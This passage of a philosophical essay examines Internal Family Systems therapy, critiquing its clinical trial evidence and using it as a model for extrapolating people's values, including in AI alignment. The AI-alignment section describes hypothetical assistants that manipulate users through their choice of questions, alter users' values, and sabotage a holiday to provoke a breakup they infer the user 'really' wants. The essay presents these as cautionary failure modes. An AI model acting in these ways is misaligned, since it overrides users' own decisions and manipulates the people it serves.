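In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson argues that to make a moral demand on people is to be prone to indignation when they disregard it. Indignation withdraws some goodwill from the wrongdoer, but it still treats him as a member of the moral community who has broken its demands. The alternative is an "objective" attitude, which treats him as a problem to understand, manage or cure. Strawson accepts that a psychoanalyst has to suspend ordinary moral reactions to a patient, but says the treatment aims to make this suspension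 less necessary. The template claim, by contrast, is that a person should settle every question of value from an attitude that suits the consulting room.

Plato would also object to a judge who is always calm. He treats the spirited part of the soul as reason's natural ally. When a man believes someone has wronged him, it seethes and fights for what he thinks just, until reason calls it back as a shepherd calls a dog. Paul Shorey, who translated the *Republic*, notes that in the *Laws* Plato says the soul cannot combat injustice without righteous indignation. He adds that the Stoics disapproved of anger in every case. To make calm a condition of good judgement is to lean towards the Stoics in a dispute that Shorey said still divided moralists in his day.

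Schwartz can fairly answer that courage is on his list of the Self's qualities, and that a calm person can see that the theft was wrong and work hard to stop the next one. Strawson does not require "indignant boilings" either, and he calls attitudes like indignation a prime realm of self-deception. Daniel's anger may partly be a way to avoid thinking about his father.

But calm can change a decision without correcting any mistake. Suppose that, while Daniel was angry, the programme mattered 1.5 times as much to him as his father's staying at home, and that once the anger stepped back, the two mattered about equally. The threshold was 1.2, so he would now stay, although he had learned nothing new about the hospital or his father. The anger may have exaggerated the programme's importance, or it may have let him feel how much a preventable death matters, and calm then dulled that feeling. He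 can't settle the question by consulting his calm state, because he is trying to find out whether that state is reliable.

Compassion is even harder to present as neutral. A judge who feels compassion for everyone will tend to be lenient, and someone who believes people should get exactly what they deserve would not accept her as impartial. Compassion may still be a good guide, and many people would say that a decision made without it is worse for that reason alone. But they would be defending compassion as a value against people who rank justice or duty higher, and they could not base that defence on the claim that the Self takes no side.

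### How much of the arbiter is left

If an arbiter's authority comes from its role, there can still be an arbiter, but someone has to fill that role. Daniel can insist on making the decision himself after hearing every part, and he can refuse to decide out of guilt at the airport. He still has to use the values he already has to rank his father and the hospital, because the role doesn't supply a ranking.

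The mediator reply replaces the arbiter with someone who only chairs the discussion. A good chair would tell Daniel when the offer expires and have him settle, before it does, how he will decide if his two wishes still conflict. He might follow a friend's advice, toss a coin, or use one of the bargaining rules that give each side a share without a judge.

Daniel can treat the Self's qualities as conditions for when to decide, provided that he uses only those both his aunt and his friend would accept. He should not trust a refusal he wrote at three in the morning after his father had a fall. He can put more trust in an answer that stays the same through several rested weeks, including some days when he is angry about the blood bank. He may still be torn at the end of those weeks, even if he is well informed and free of panic. Watson allows that a person's standpoint may contain conflicts that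 nothing in it can resolve. Daniel would then have to choose without having discovered which choice was right.

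## What the clinical studies show about benefit and harm

IFS could still be a good therapy even if Daniel's Self has no authority over his values. Researchers can test whether it relieves nightmares, depression or chronic pain by giving some people IFS and others something else, but they have rarely done so. Half of the six main studies had no comparison group, and the largest had 79 participants.

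Shadick, Sowell and colleagues (2013), in *A randomized controlled trial of an internal family systems-based psychotherapeutic intervention*, treated people with rheumatoid arthritis. Haddock, Weiler and colleagues (2017), in *The Efficacy of Internal Family Systems Therapy in the Treatment of Depression*, treated students with symptoms of depression. Hilary Hodgdon and colleagues (2021) gave individual IFS to adults with PTSD who had experienced several childhood traumas.

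The other three studies tested an online group programme called PARTS (Program for Alleviating and Resolving Trauma and Stress) at a public health system near Boston. *Online group-based internal family systems treatment for posttraumatic stress disorder* (Comeau, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports the first. *A pilot study of an online group-based Internal Family Systems intervention* (Ally, Tobiasz-Veltz and colleagues, 2025) tested a shorter version for people who also had a substance use disorder. *A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment* (Joss, Comeau and colleagues, 2026) was the first to compare PARTS with another treatment.

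| Study | People | Treatment | Comparison | Main measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadick and colleagues | 79 with rheumatoid arthritis | Nine months of IFS | Information sent by post | Pain, physical function, mood, disease activity | Less pain and better function at nine months; less joint pain and depression a year later; no lasting change in anxiety or disease activity |
| Haddock and colleagues | 37 female students with depressive symptoms | IFS | Established treatment such as cognitive behavioural therapy | Depressive symptoms | Both groups improved; no significant difference |
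| Hodgdon and colleagues | 17 with PTSD | 16 individual sessions | None | Clinician-rated PTSD symptoms | 92% no longer had PTSD a month later, but not 92% of all 17 |
| Comeau and colleagues | 15 with PTSD | 16 group and 8 individual sessions | None | Clinician-rated PTSD symptoms | Symptoms fell; 8 of 15 improved by 10 points or more |
| Ally and colleagues (2025) | 10 with PTSD and substance use disorder | 12 group and 6 individual sessions | None | Self-rated PTSD symptoms and craving | Both fell; 7 people finished |
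| Joss and colleagues | 60 with PTSD | 16 group and 8 individual sessions | A nature-based programme of the same length | Clinician-rated PTSD symptoms | Both groups improved; no significant difference |

### Arthritis, depression and a government registry

Shadick and colleagues, who included Schwartz, ran the first randomised trial of IFS. They assigned 39 people to nine months of IFS and posted information about arthritis and how to manage it to the other 40. By the end of treatment, the IFS group had improved more in overall pain and physical function, by roughly 0.5 and 0.6 standard deviations. A year later, it still compared well with the other group on joint pain, depression and self-compassion. There was no lasting improvement in anxiety, disease activity or self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to cope).

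These gains are encouraging, but the control group was easy to outperform because it received reading material while the treatment group had months of a therapist's attention. Shadick and colleagues also reported on eight outcomes. If these were independent, a useless treatment would still produce at least one statistically significant difference about a third of the time, but two or more only about 6% of the time. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain all the gains. It could easily explain one or two, because chance alone would produce each result in at least about one in a hundred trials.

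Disease activity is the most informative of the eight because rheumatologists scored it without knowing who had received IFS. In a passage McAllen quotes from *No Bad Parts*, Schwartz says the participants questioned the pain in their joints, and that parts replied with threats such as "We're going to cripple you so you can't keep doing this." McAllen thinks this comes close to blaming patients for an autoimmune disease. Schwartz's account also fits the results poorly. If parts had been driving the disease to force these women to rest, disease activity should have fallen and stayed down once someone listened to them. The lasting gains were in how people felt, and someone who is less depressed may find sore joints easier to live with.

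In 2015 the US government's National Registry of Evidence-based Programs and Practices listed IFS on the basis of the arthritis trial. According to *A clinical and methodological analysis of The Cut’s flawed coverage*, a defence of IFS published on Substack, the registry rated it "effective" for general functioning and well-being, and "promising" for depression, self-concept, and phobia, panic and generalised anxiety disorders. The trial could not support the ratings for panic and phobia, because it had not recruited people for either condition and anxiety showed no lasting improvement.

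Haddock and colleagues came closer to an ordinary test of a talking therapy, because their comparison group also received a real treatment. Depressive symptoms fell in both groups, with no significant difference in the size or speed of the fall. The students were not severely ill. McAllen reports that the study excluded anyone with an official psychiatric diagnosis, symptoms of PTSD, an eating disorder, a past suicide attempt or current thoughts of suicide. It therefore provides very little guidance on whether to use IFS with suicidal patients.

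### PTSD without a comparison group

In Hodgdon's study, 92% of participants no longer met the criteria for PTSD a month after IFS treatment. The registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Internal Family Systems (IFS) Therapy*, lists 17 people enrolled for sixteen 90-minute sessions. All had depression and moderately severe PTSD, and had been through at least two traumatic events before they turned 18.

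But the 92% can't be a share of all 17 people who enrolled, since 15 out of 17 is 88% and 16 is 94%. It fits 12 out of 13, or 11 out of 12, so it must leave out at least four people, most probably because they dropped out or missed the final interview. If all of them still had PTSD, the recovery rate would be 12 out of 17, or 71% (65% if the original count was 11 out of 12). This is the worst case, since some of the missing people may have recovered too. It is still safer to quote than 92%, because people may quit therapy when it isn't helping.

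The 71% recovery rate is hard to interpret because we don't know how many of these 17 people would have recovered without IFS. The sample is also so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 90%. Hodgdon's team admitted only people who scored at least 55 on the standard PTSD interview. Because symptoms vary from month to month, a group selected for high scores will tend to score lower the next time, even without treatment. Some people near the diagnostic cutoff would lose the diagnosis after a fairly small change.

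The study's registration is weaker evidence than usual that the main outcome wasn't changed after the researchers saw the data. Researchers register a trial in advance so that readers can check this, but the entry reproduced in Syfrah (2021) shows that the team first submitted the registration in March 2017, after the last patient had finished in July 2016. The main outcome listed, the PTSD interview score, is at least the obvious choice.

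Comeau and colleagues studied PARTS in 15 patients, who attended 90-minute groups for 16 weeks and had eight individual sessions. Symptoms had fallen by 0.7 standard deviations when the programme ended and by 0.9 at week 24. By then, eight patients (53%) had improved by at least 10 points on the clinician's scale. This figure is more trustworthy than Hodgdon's 92% because it is calculated from all 15 patients.

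The ten people in the 2025 pilot by Ally and colleagues had, on average, been through seven kinds of traumatic event and had used drugs on 17 or 18 of the 30 days before they enrolled. Their PTSD scores started at an average of 47.5 on an 80-point checklist and fell by 1.7 points a week, or about 20 points over the 12 weeks. Craving fell by a quarter of a point a week, or 3 points in total on a 30-point scale. Ally and colleagues did not track how much people drank or used drugs, so the pilot can't show whether they drank or used less as their craving fell.

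Ally and colleagues write that 54% of the pilot's sample improved by a meaningful amount, but 54% of ten people is not a whole number. The 86% acceptability rating they report for the programme comes only from the seven participants who finished. It leaves out the three who had left, whose opinions would probably have been more useful.

Tobiasz Veltz (2025), in *Efficacy of an Online, Group-Based Internal Family Systems (IFS) Intervention*, pooled four studies of the online groups, with 76 participants. Each cluster of PTSD symptoms, such as flashbacks or avoidance, fell by 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations. Pooling makes the estimate of the change somewhat more precise but doesn't make its cause any clearer, because the passing of time, a sympathetic group and the end of a bad spell would affect all four studies in the same direction.

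### PARTS against a nature programme

To isolate the effect of IFS, Joss and colleagues used an active control, a comparison treatment that gave patients similar time and attention but didn't include IFS. They randomly assigned 30 patients with PTSD to the IFS program PARTS and 30 to "Nature-Based Stress Reduction for Trauma Survivors". Both treatments offered 16 weekly group sessions and eight individual sessions. Clinicians scored patients' symptoms with the current version of the standard PTSD interview.

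Symptoms fell substantially in both the PARTS group and the group given a nature-based programme, and the difference between the groups was not significant. Much of the benefit, and possibly all of it, may therefore come from what the two programmes had in common rather than from unblending and unburdening. The trial had no untreated group, so some of the improvement may also have come from time alone.

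With only 30 people in each group, the comparison can't establish that the two programmes work equally well. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(1/30 + 1/30), or 0.26 standard deviations. The true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.72 standard deviations, to give an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level. A correction for small samples raises this to 0.74.

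PARTS would have needed a very large advantage over the nature programme to have a good chance of being found better in this trial. The difference would have had to be about as large as the total improvement of 0.7 standard deviations that Comeau and colleagues found by the end of PARTS in the first study.

Joss and colleagues showed neither that PARTS is superior to the other programme nor that the two are equivalent. If PARTS were better by 0.3 standard deviations, a difference many patients would value, a trial of this size would detect it only about one time in five. Even if the two groups had finished with identical averages, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.52 to +0.52 standard deviations, so either programme could be better by half a standard deviation.

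A trial would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.3 standard deviations, and about 190 to have the same chance of ruling out a difference that large if there were none. Adjusting for patients' initial scores would reduce these numbers somewhat, and dropouts would increase them. Haddock and colleagues' comparison has the same weakness, with even fewer people. If their groups were about equal in size, the true difference would have needed to be close to a full standard deviation for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

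PARTS patients did attend more group sessions than patients in the alternative treatment, and they were more satisfied. Attendance matters because many patients leave treatment early. Ally and colleagues cite a review in which only 62% of people with both PTSD and substance use disorder completed therapies that focus on the past, and 51% completed those that focus on the present. If patients like PARTS enough to keep coming, a clinic has a reason to offer it even if it works no better than the alternative. In this trial, though, better attendance did not lead to a detectable difference in symptoms.

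People with a stake in IFS have been involved in most of this research. Schwartz co-authored the arthritis trial and Hodgdon's study, and Martha Sweezy, who wrote the current textbook with him, co-authored the arthritis trial and all three PARTS studies. The Foundation for Self Leadership, the IFS Institute's non-profit partner, paid for the randomised PARTS trial, according to the IFS Institute's *New Research Milestone*. The foundation also funded the first study of PARTS, and Decentrialz's *Program for Alleviating and Reducing Trauma, Stress, and Substance Use* lists it as a sponsor of the 2025 pilot. Such funding is common for a new therapy, and the Institute states that the researchers worked independently. Sponsors generally hope for a favourable result, so a result that doesn't favour the therapy is easier to trust.

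The Institute's announcement gives a more favorable impression than the abstract. It reports large improvements in both groups and better attendance and satisfaction in the PARTS group, but leaves out that the difference in symptoms between the groups was not significant.

The remaining evidence does not change much. A 2025 scoping review by Buys in *Clinical Psychologist* mapped the existing research, but reviews of this type usually do not combine results into one estimate. Happiful's *Internal Family Systems (IFS)* quotes the review as calling IFS a "promising treatment", particularly for chronic pain, depression and PTSD, and links that verdict to successful case studies. "Promising" is fair if it means that IFS deserves larger trials. The Substack defence adds two studies from 2024. In one, PTSD symptoms and anxiety fell after IFS. In the other, women with childhood trauma improved with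 both IFS and a mindfulness-based therapy, the same pattern that Haddock and Joss found. The 2026 study by Ally and colleagues also followed patients in PARTS, again without a control group.

IFS has some clinical evidence behind it. In small studies, people who receive it usually improve. In two comparisons with another active treatment, they improved about as much as the other group, though the margin of error was wide. None of these trials has shown that IFS works better than another treatment that gives people as much attention.

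### Castlewood and the two men named Schwartz

In October 2025, New York magazine's site The Cut published an article connecting IFS with the Castlewood Treatment Center, whose former co-director had faced several malpractice lawsuits. The lawsuits accused him of using hypnosis and other suggestive methods to implant false memories in patients. Some patients reportedly came to believe that they had belonged to satanic cults, and some were allegedly pressured to cut off contact with their families. The article describes a woman, under the name Elizabeth, who recovered memories of sexual abuse while she was at Castlewood. Her father disputes the memories, but she still believes them and her mother supports her.

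The co-director was Mark Schwartz. *A clinical and methodological analysis of The Cut’s flawed coverage* accuses the magazine of conflating him with Richard Schwartz, who founded IFS and is not related to him. It quotes a statement from the IFS Institute that no Castlewood lawsuit named Richard Schwartz and that he was never a therapist for the clinic's clients. According to the statement, he was a consultant there, trained the staff and took part in some patient sessions.

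The claim that therapists at Castlewood implanted false memories is an allegation, but Richard Schwartz's own institute confirms that he worked there as a consultant and trainer. Whether IFS bears any responsibility is a matter of opinion. The rebuttal is right that a reader who confused the two men would think much worse of IFS than the evidence allows. Clearing up the confusion doesn't rule out that IFS played a part in what happened, because its founder had trained people who worked there.

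The rebuttal's main argument is that Castlewood's methods were not IFS, because IFS forbids therapists to suggest memories or interpret them for the client. This describes the rules fairly, but it is a weak defence of the therapy in practice because it excludes every case in which a therapist harmed a client by suggestion. Clients need to know what happens when ordinary therapists, who sometimes break the rules, try to use IFS.

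The rebuttal also cites a meta-analysis in which non-directive instructions carried a much lower risk of false memories than guided imagery or pressure to respond. This finding supports IFS only if its sessions resemble the safer kind, and they have features of both. Ally and colleagues call IFS methods "non-directed" but include visual imagery among them. Ruth had a fairly low risk of forming a false memory in her session because she had always remembered the teacher reading out her essay. A client who doesn't know why she is afraid, and who waits with her eyes closed for an exile to show her, has less to check the image against.

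Brownstone and colleagues report that former clients have sued IFS practitioners over false memories, and cite a case from 2022. A lawsuit is evidence that a client felt harmed, but establishing what the therapist did takes a court or an investigation. Nobody seems to have counted how often such complaints arise, so we can't calculate a rate of harm from them. The possibility that IFS contributes to false memories is plausible enough to take seriously, because a therapist's expectations can easily shape the parts that clients report.

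Both critics and defenders of IFS worry about training. In April 2024, Brownstone and colleagues found 45,764 therapists listed on PsychologyToday.com who mentioned using IFS. According to the rebuttal, the IFS Institute has trained around 15,000, so it is unclear where the other 30,000 learned it. Official training does not guarantee competence either. McAllen reports that the basic course lasts roughly 100 hours and that, until 2024, the Institute accepted people with no licence to practise therapy.

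### The people the trials left out

Brownstone and colleagues raise another concern, about clients with psychosis, who may already have trouble telling their own thoughts from outside voices. Asking these clients to talk to separate beings inside themselves might make this worse. Brownstone and colleagues say they have seen signs, in hospitals and private practice, that therapists use IFS too freely with people who have psychotic symptoms. This is professional opinion based on clinical experience, and they write cautiously that the therapy "might be disorganizing" for these clients.

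The outcome studies excluded the patients most likely to come to harm, so a clean safety record in the trials would provide almost no evidence about the risk to those patients. Hodgdon's team excluded anyone with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or dissociative identity disorder, in which a person has two or more distinct personality states. Ally and colleagues excluded people with psychosis, mania or severe depression from the 2025 pilot. These exclusions were sensible precautions in early research.

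Therapists do use IFS with such patients. Brownstone and colleagues note that many courses in EMDR, another trauma therapy, recommend adding IFS when a client has complex trauma and dissociation. They think this may be risky, since the usual treatment for dissociation works in careful stages and tries to bring the separated experiences together. An IFS therapist might reply that parts which talk to each other are already coming together. But some of the concern comes from within IFS. Joanne Twombly, who has written a book on adapting it for dissociative clients, commented under the article that she found it "majorly concerning" to treat every diagnosis with standard IFS and no coping skills. The Substack rebuttal also accepts that IFS doesn't suit everyone, and that highly dissociative and acutely unstable clients need particular care.

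McAllen also raises a risk in what Schwartz writes about medication. She reads him as thinking it can help calm firefighters, but he warns readers not to expect to achieve much "inner work" while taking it. A patient with bipolar disorder who read that warning could conclude that they should stop their medication, which would be dangerous. McAllen offers no case of a patient who stopped taking a drug for this reason.

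Little has been published about harm to the people who did take part. In the 2025 pilot, Ally and colleagues asked participants about health problems, made check-in calls, and sent reports to an ethics board and an independent monitor, but the main text of their paper gives no count of adverse events. The abstracts of the two larger randomised trials give no figures either.

Excluding Haddock's students, the studies in the table assigned 111 people to IFS. Even if none of them had suffered serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 2.7%, or about 1 in 37. A harm that affected 1 client in 200 would more likely than not be absent from a group of 111. With thousands of therapists offering IFS, a risk of that size would affect many clients.

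A questionnaire on symptoms could also miss the harm that critics fear most. If a woman came to believe, wrongly, that her father had abused her, she might feel that her life finally made sense and report fewer nightmares, and researchers would then count her as a success. To detect this harm, they would have to ask participants whether therapy had given them new memories or led them to break with their families, and then follow them for years.

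### What none of the trials measured

The comparison between PARTS and the nature programme can't settle whether parts exist. Even if PARTS had clearly done better, it might have worked for reasons other than the ones its inventor proposed. The lack of a significant difference isn't evidence against parts, because a person who has parts could also feel better after a programme about nature.

Self-compassion improved in the arthritis trial and in the first PARTS study, but those improvements don't show what the Self is.

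The studies have even less bearing on how to reconcile values. The researchers selected people who had arthritis, depressive symptoms or PTSD, not people who were torn between two things they cared about. Daniel's dilemma would not have qualified him for any of these studies. He might score close to zero on a PTSD checklist both before and after therapy, even if he had spent the time in between deciding whether to leave his father. The two-chair experiments did recruit undecided people and measure their indecision, but they did not test IFS.

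Relief from symptoms can still matter to a person's choices. Avoidance is one of the main symptoms of PTSD, and someone who panics whenever she enters a hospital can't find out whether she would like to be a nurse. If therapy lets her go in, she gains an option and can learn things about the work that she couldn't have learned from home.

Of these studies, *A Clinical N-of-1 Time Series* probably came closest to examining values. It followed a few Christian clients with histories of childhood trauma through eight sessions of a therapy that included IFS. An N-of-1 study tracks each person separately over time. The clients' symptoms of trauma, anxiety and depression fell, and their scores for hope, love of God, love of self and access to the Self rose, but their forgiveness scores did not. A therapist who regards forgiveness as part of healing might find that disappointing, but a client who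 thinks the person who hurt her hasn't earned forgiveness might disagree, and the questionnaire scores can't settle which of them is right.

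## Using the model to work out what a person would value on reflection

The client who refuses to forgive might insist that she would feel the same however much she learned, while her therapist might be sure that she would change her mind. They disagree about the result of a value extrapolation, and they can't settle the question until they agree on how to do the extrapolation. Most proposals treat the person as a single agent, but IFS suggests a way to do it for someone with conflicting parts.

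### Knowing more and wishing to be better

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands Fred box A respects his decision but ignores his *volition*, Yudkowsky's term for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should pursue what humanity would wish for if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured together. The AI would act where these wishes agree.

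Even one person's extrapolated wishes may conflict, and Yudkowsky names several possible problems. *Spread* means that the extrapolation could have several outcomes. *Muddle* means that a volition is self-contradictory, as when a man would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. If spread and muddle are too great, Yudkowsky wants the AI to ask for help or shut down rather than guess. He would also trust a distant volition more as a reason to avoid something than as a reason to do it.

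He is stricter with human helpers. He thinks that in everyday life nobody should extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people do it badly and are too keen to run other people's lives. That rule would apply to a therapist who tells Ruth what she really wants.

### Advisers who know everything

Moral philosophers had already developed a similar idea, the *ideal adviser*. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), an ordinary person A becomes A+, who knows everything about himself and his circumstances and makes no mistakes about how to reach his goals. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position.

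In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film. She should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her already knows and has no wish to look. She therefore needs this adviser's recommendation for someone in her position, and can't just copy the adviser's wishes.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable. One reason, as crazy88 explains, is that a person's outlook changes over time, so Daniel has many ideal advisers. The one based on Daniel at 35 might tell him to go to Sierra Leone, while the one based on Daniel at 60 might tell him to stay home.

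Sobel also argues that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make a person unfit to judge another. To get round this, an adviser would have to live each life, forget it before starting the next, and finally remember them all. Sobel doubts that a sudden memory of a life would convey what living it was like, and he thinks the process might drive the adviser mad. Even a sane adviser might see Daniel's ordinary life as we would see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that Daniel would be better off dead.

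The philosopher Connie Rosati asks why anyone should care what an adviser who is an idealized version of themselves would want. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' failings. To understand how much this hurts them, her adviser needs empathy that the woman lacks, and the wishes of someone so different may not move her. A person who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her loves it. Rosati adds that an adviser who could fully appreciate both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one would have no settled personality on which to base a preference for either.

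Norlin replies that these objections apply only if the adviser has to know everything. An adviser who knows all that the person herself could know might avoid them. Rosati herself writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Ruth comes close to these conditions when she has unblended and telephoned the firm. Beaulieu responds differently in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, by counting a person's ideals among her motives, so that the adviser also considers what kind of person she hopes to become.

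Extrapolation may also have a more modest purpose than defining what is good for someone. According to crazy88, Yudkowsky needs only a way for an AI to find out roughly what people value, and such a method can be useful even if it sometimes fails. Many extrapolated versions of Daniel could vote and trade with one another, which would answer Sobel's complaint about too many voices. But they would need an aggregation rule, and *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (Adler 2016) raises the same problem for a community of ideal advisers.

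A more basic doubt is whether there is a reason to idealise anyone. The philosopher David Enoch, quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, points out that people charge a watch's battery because they want its reading to match the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the reading determined the time, a flat battery would do no harm. So if Daniel's judgement makes something valuable for him, it is unclear why he should consult his rested judgement rather than his tired one. He can answer that he cares about being right about his father's prognosis. That justifies correcting his factual mistakes, but not making him calmer or kinder.

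Daniel could choose a procedure by asking which one he trusts now, but he may be as divided about that as about the job. He could ask which one a wiser Daniel would choose, but he would need a procedure to find out what the wiser Daniel thinks. He also cannot rely on being glad of the result afterwards, because a procedure that made him gentler would probably leave him pleased with the change, and one that hardened him might do the same. Yudkowsky accepts that somebody has to choose a starting point, and that different reasonable starting points may lead to different results, each of which looks best by its own standard.

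### Four ways for an AI to serve a divided person

Researchers call an AI *aligned* with a person if it does what the person wants. Kulveit (2018), in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, points out that "what the person wants" could mean at least four things if the person consists of several subagents. Here is what each would mean for Ruth.

| What the AI aligns with | What it might do for Ruth | What could go wrong |
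|---|---|---|
| The outcome of her inner conflict, without asking her | Notice that she watches videos every night and suggest better ones | Only the winning side has any influence |
| The outcome, with questions | Ask whether she still wants the job | The wording of a question can bring a different subagent forward |
| The whole system, including how her subagents reach a decision | Build a detailed model of her and let it think for longer | Some subagents may gain more from the extra thinking than others |
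| Whatever she wants it to do, with the AI left to work out what that means | Settle on an interpretation that some side of her would accept | There may be more than one stable interpretation |

The choice of question can influence which part of a person answers, and this risk is easy to miss because asking seems respectful. "Can you really face this tonight?" invites Ruth's manager part to answer, while "Where would you like to be in five years?" invites her ambition. Kulveit warns that an AI free to choose its questions would have a great deal of power to manipulate the person it was consulting.

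Kulveit calls his account of the mind a best guess. His argument requires only conflicting drives and some process that turns them into action, so it doesn't depend on IFS being true.

*The self-unalignment problem* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) presents a simple model in which a person has several parts with different goals, one shared picture of the world, and an aggregation process that turns what the parts want into what the person does. "What the person wants" could then mean what the process produces, what each part wants, or what a better process would produce. A better process might be one that makes every available change that would help one part without hurting any other.

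Suppose the AI acts on whatever the person's existing decision process produces. Kulveit and Hadshar imagine someone who asks for help being more productive at work. The AI notices that friends, family, sport and art compete with work for the user's attention, so it makes the user care less about them. The user becomes more productive, as requested, but loses much of what made life worth living.

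An AI that tries to infer the values behind a request can do as much damage. In another of their examples, someone asks for a nice place to go on holiday with a partner. The AI simulates years of the user's inner dialogue and decides that only a fear of living alone keeps the couple together, and that the user would want to break up on reflection. So it books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel. The AI may be right about the fear, but it has replaced the user's way of making decisions with its own.

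Alternatively, the AI could copy the whole system and give every part more time to think. Kulveit and Hadshar doubt that this would preserve the balance between the parts. Ruth's ambition is good with words and could use a thousand extra hours to produce arguments, while her pleasure in lunch with her colleagues would gain very little from the extra time. She might end up wanting the job because one of her motives was easier to argue for.

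Kulveit and Hadshar think coherent extrapolated volition at least aims at the right problem, but say it is far from precise enough for engineers to build. They also doubt that appealing to people's preferences about their own preferences would help much, because those can conflict too.

### A procedure built from IFS

The AI in the holiday example reasons a little like an overconfident IFS therapist. It finds a fear, treats an attachment as the product of that fear and concludes that the attachment should go. An important difference is that the client does the reflecting in an ordinary IFS session. Used as an extrapolation procedure, such a session would have five steps.

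1. The person unblends from every part with a strong opinion.
2. She hears each part and asks what it wants and what it fears.
3. She checks the fears against the facts and lets go of those that are out of date.
4. Her Self takes the lead and reaches a judgement, while the parts remain free to object.
5. She acts on the judgement, or asks someone else to help her act on it.

This procedure partly overlaps with Yudkowsky's formula. The third step is a small version of knowing more, and the fourth is a version of being more the person one wishes to be. The procedure doesn't make Ruth think faster or live through another fifty years.

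Simply asking Ruth whether she wants the job gets the opinion of whichever part is active that evening, whereas the procedure gives a quiet attachment to her colleagues a chance to come up. It would also keep her from counting the same shame twice, once for her critic part and once for her manager part.

Ruth is also likely to understand the result, because she has followed every step that led to it. In Yudkowsky's terms, the distance is short. That weakens Rosati's objection, since the adviser is Ruth on a good day, with much the same tastes and memories, rather than a stranger who has lived many lives. The drawback is that she can correct only the mistakes she can find.

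Checking Ruth's fears is harder than it sounds. Kulveit argues that beliefs and motives are so entangled in the mind that they can hardly be separated, and that someone who strongly expects to fail may act in ways that cause failure. If Ruth mumbles through an interview because she expects contempt, the interviewers may well be unimpressed, and her fear will look accurate. So she would learn more from other applicants' experience than from her own.

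The arbiter's dilemma recurs in the fourth step, because the Self must either bring in a preference of its own or leave the ranking to the parts. Even if Ruth solved it, she would still have to decide which part to hear first, who should guide her and when to stop.

IFS therapists approach protectors before exiles, but that rule doesn't tell Daniel which of two wishes to hear first. If he begins with his love for his father, he may picture an old man trying to button his shirt, and taking the post abroad may then seem like desertion. If he begins with the woman who bled to death, staying at home may seem selfish. The wish he hears first affects his mood when he listens to the second, so his conclusion may depend on the order.

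The guide decides which answers to follow up and which fears to call outdated, and can shape what the parts report simply by expecting it. A guide who thinks adult children owe their parents care may interpret Daniel's guilt as a value, while one who thinks families ask too much may interpret it as a burden to let go of.

A guide can also determine the answer by choosing when to stop. Suppose that each week Daniel is equally likely to feel at peace with going or with staying, whatever he felt the week before. His guide, without realising it, ends the sessions the first time he feels at peace with going. The chance that this happens within five weeks is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. A guide who stopped the first time Daniel felt at peace with staying would be just as likely to get that answer. In both cases Daniel would honestly report that he had listened to all his parts and reached a peaceful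 decision.

### A cruel motive

A procedure for finding out what people value should account for people who value terrible things. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to murder Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. Fred actually hates Steve, and his explanation is a rationalisation. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

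Schwartz's principle that there are no bad parts leads to a similar answer through different reasoning. The therapist looks for the need behind a destructive motive and helps the part find a different way to meet it. Suppose Martin refuses to let his flats to immigrants because a tenant from abroad once left owing him a year's rent, and he nearly lost the building. He needs financial security, and asking every applicant for references would meet that need better than excluding foreigners. Martin would probably agree once he had calmed down.

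His brother Colin is a harder case. Colin has never lost a penny to a tenant. He turns immigrants away because he enjoys the feeling that his own people rank above them, and he has no wish to be different. A therapist could say that he needs self-respect, which he might get from restoring old furniture. But one could equally say that he needs to stand above other people, which requires somebody below him. The therapist prefers the first description because it leads to a harmless strategy, which is a decent reason but isn't evidence about what Colin values.

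The same method can explain away admirable motives. A therapist could tell Daniel that his wish to train midwives comes from a need to feel useful, which he could satisfy at a clinic near his father's house. Daniel would protest that he wants women in Sierra Leone to survive childbirth, whether or not helping them makes him feel useful. If that protest counts, so does Colin's when he says he wants higher rank and not a hobby. The distinction between need and strategy works well when the person agrees that the new strategy gives him what he wanted, but if he doesn't agree, the guide has replaced one value with another.

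Yudkowsky considers building in a preference for the kinder emotions, so that the AI would extrapolate compassion but not hatred. He objects that somebody has to decide that compassion is good and hatred bad, and he would rather extrapolate that judgement from people's own wish to be better. He admits that if most people lacked that wish, the result might permit them to create and torture conscious beings.

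The IFS procedure rules out in advance any conclusion in favour of cruelty, because the guide would take it as a sign that a part was still active. Many people would welcome that safeguard, but it comes from Schwartz's values and would apply even if Colin's own reflection led him to a different conclusion.

It would be more honest to ask separately what Colin values and what anyone should help him do. Yudkowsky says he would not murder Steve for Fred, whatever Fred's volition was, because he has ethics of his own. Similarly, a guide could report that Colin still wants to exclude immigrants after careful reflection, and refuse to help. The families who need somewhere to live are owed fair treatment whether or not anyone finds a kind motive in their landlord.

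### A calm plan and a distressed refusal

At work, Daniel sees people's calm judgements conflict with their distressed ones. Leila is expecting her second child and plans to give birth without an epidural. She had one last time and disliked the numbness, and this time she wants to be able to walk around. She knows the risks and benefits, and when she consults her parts at the kitchen table, none of them objects. Nine hours into labour, she begs for an epidural.

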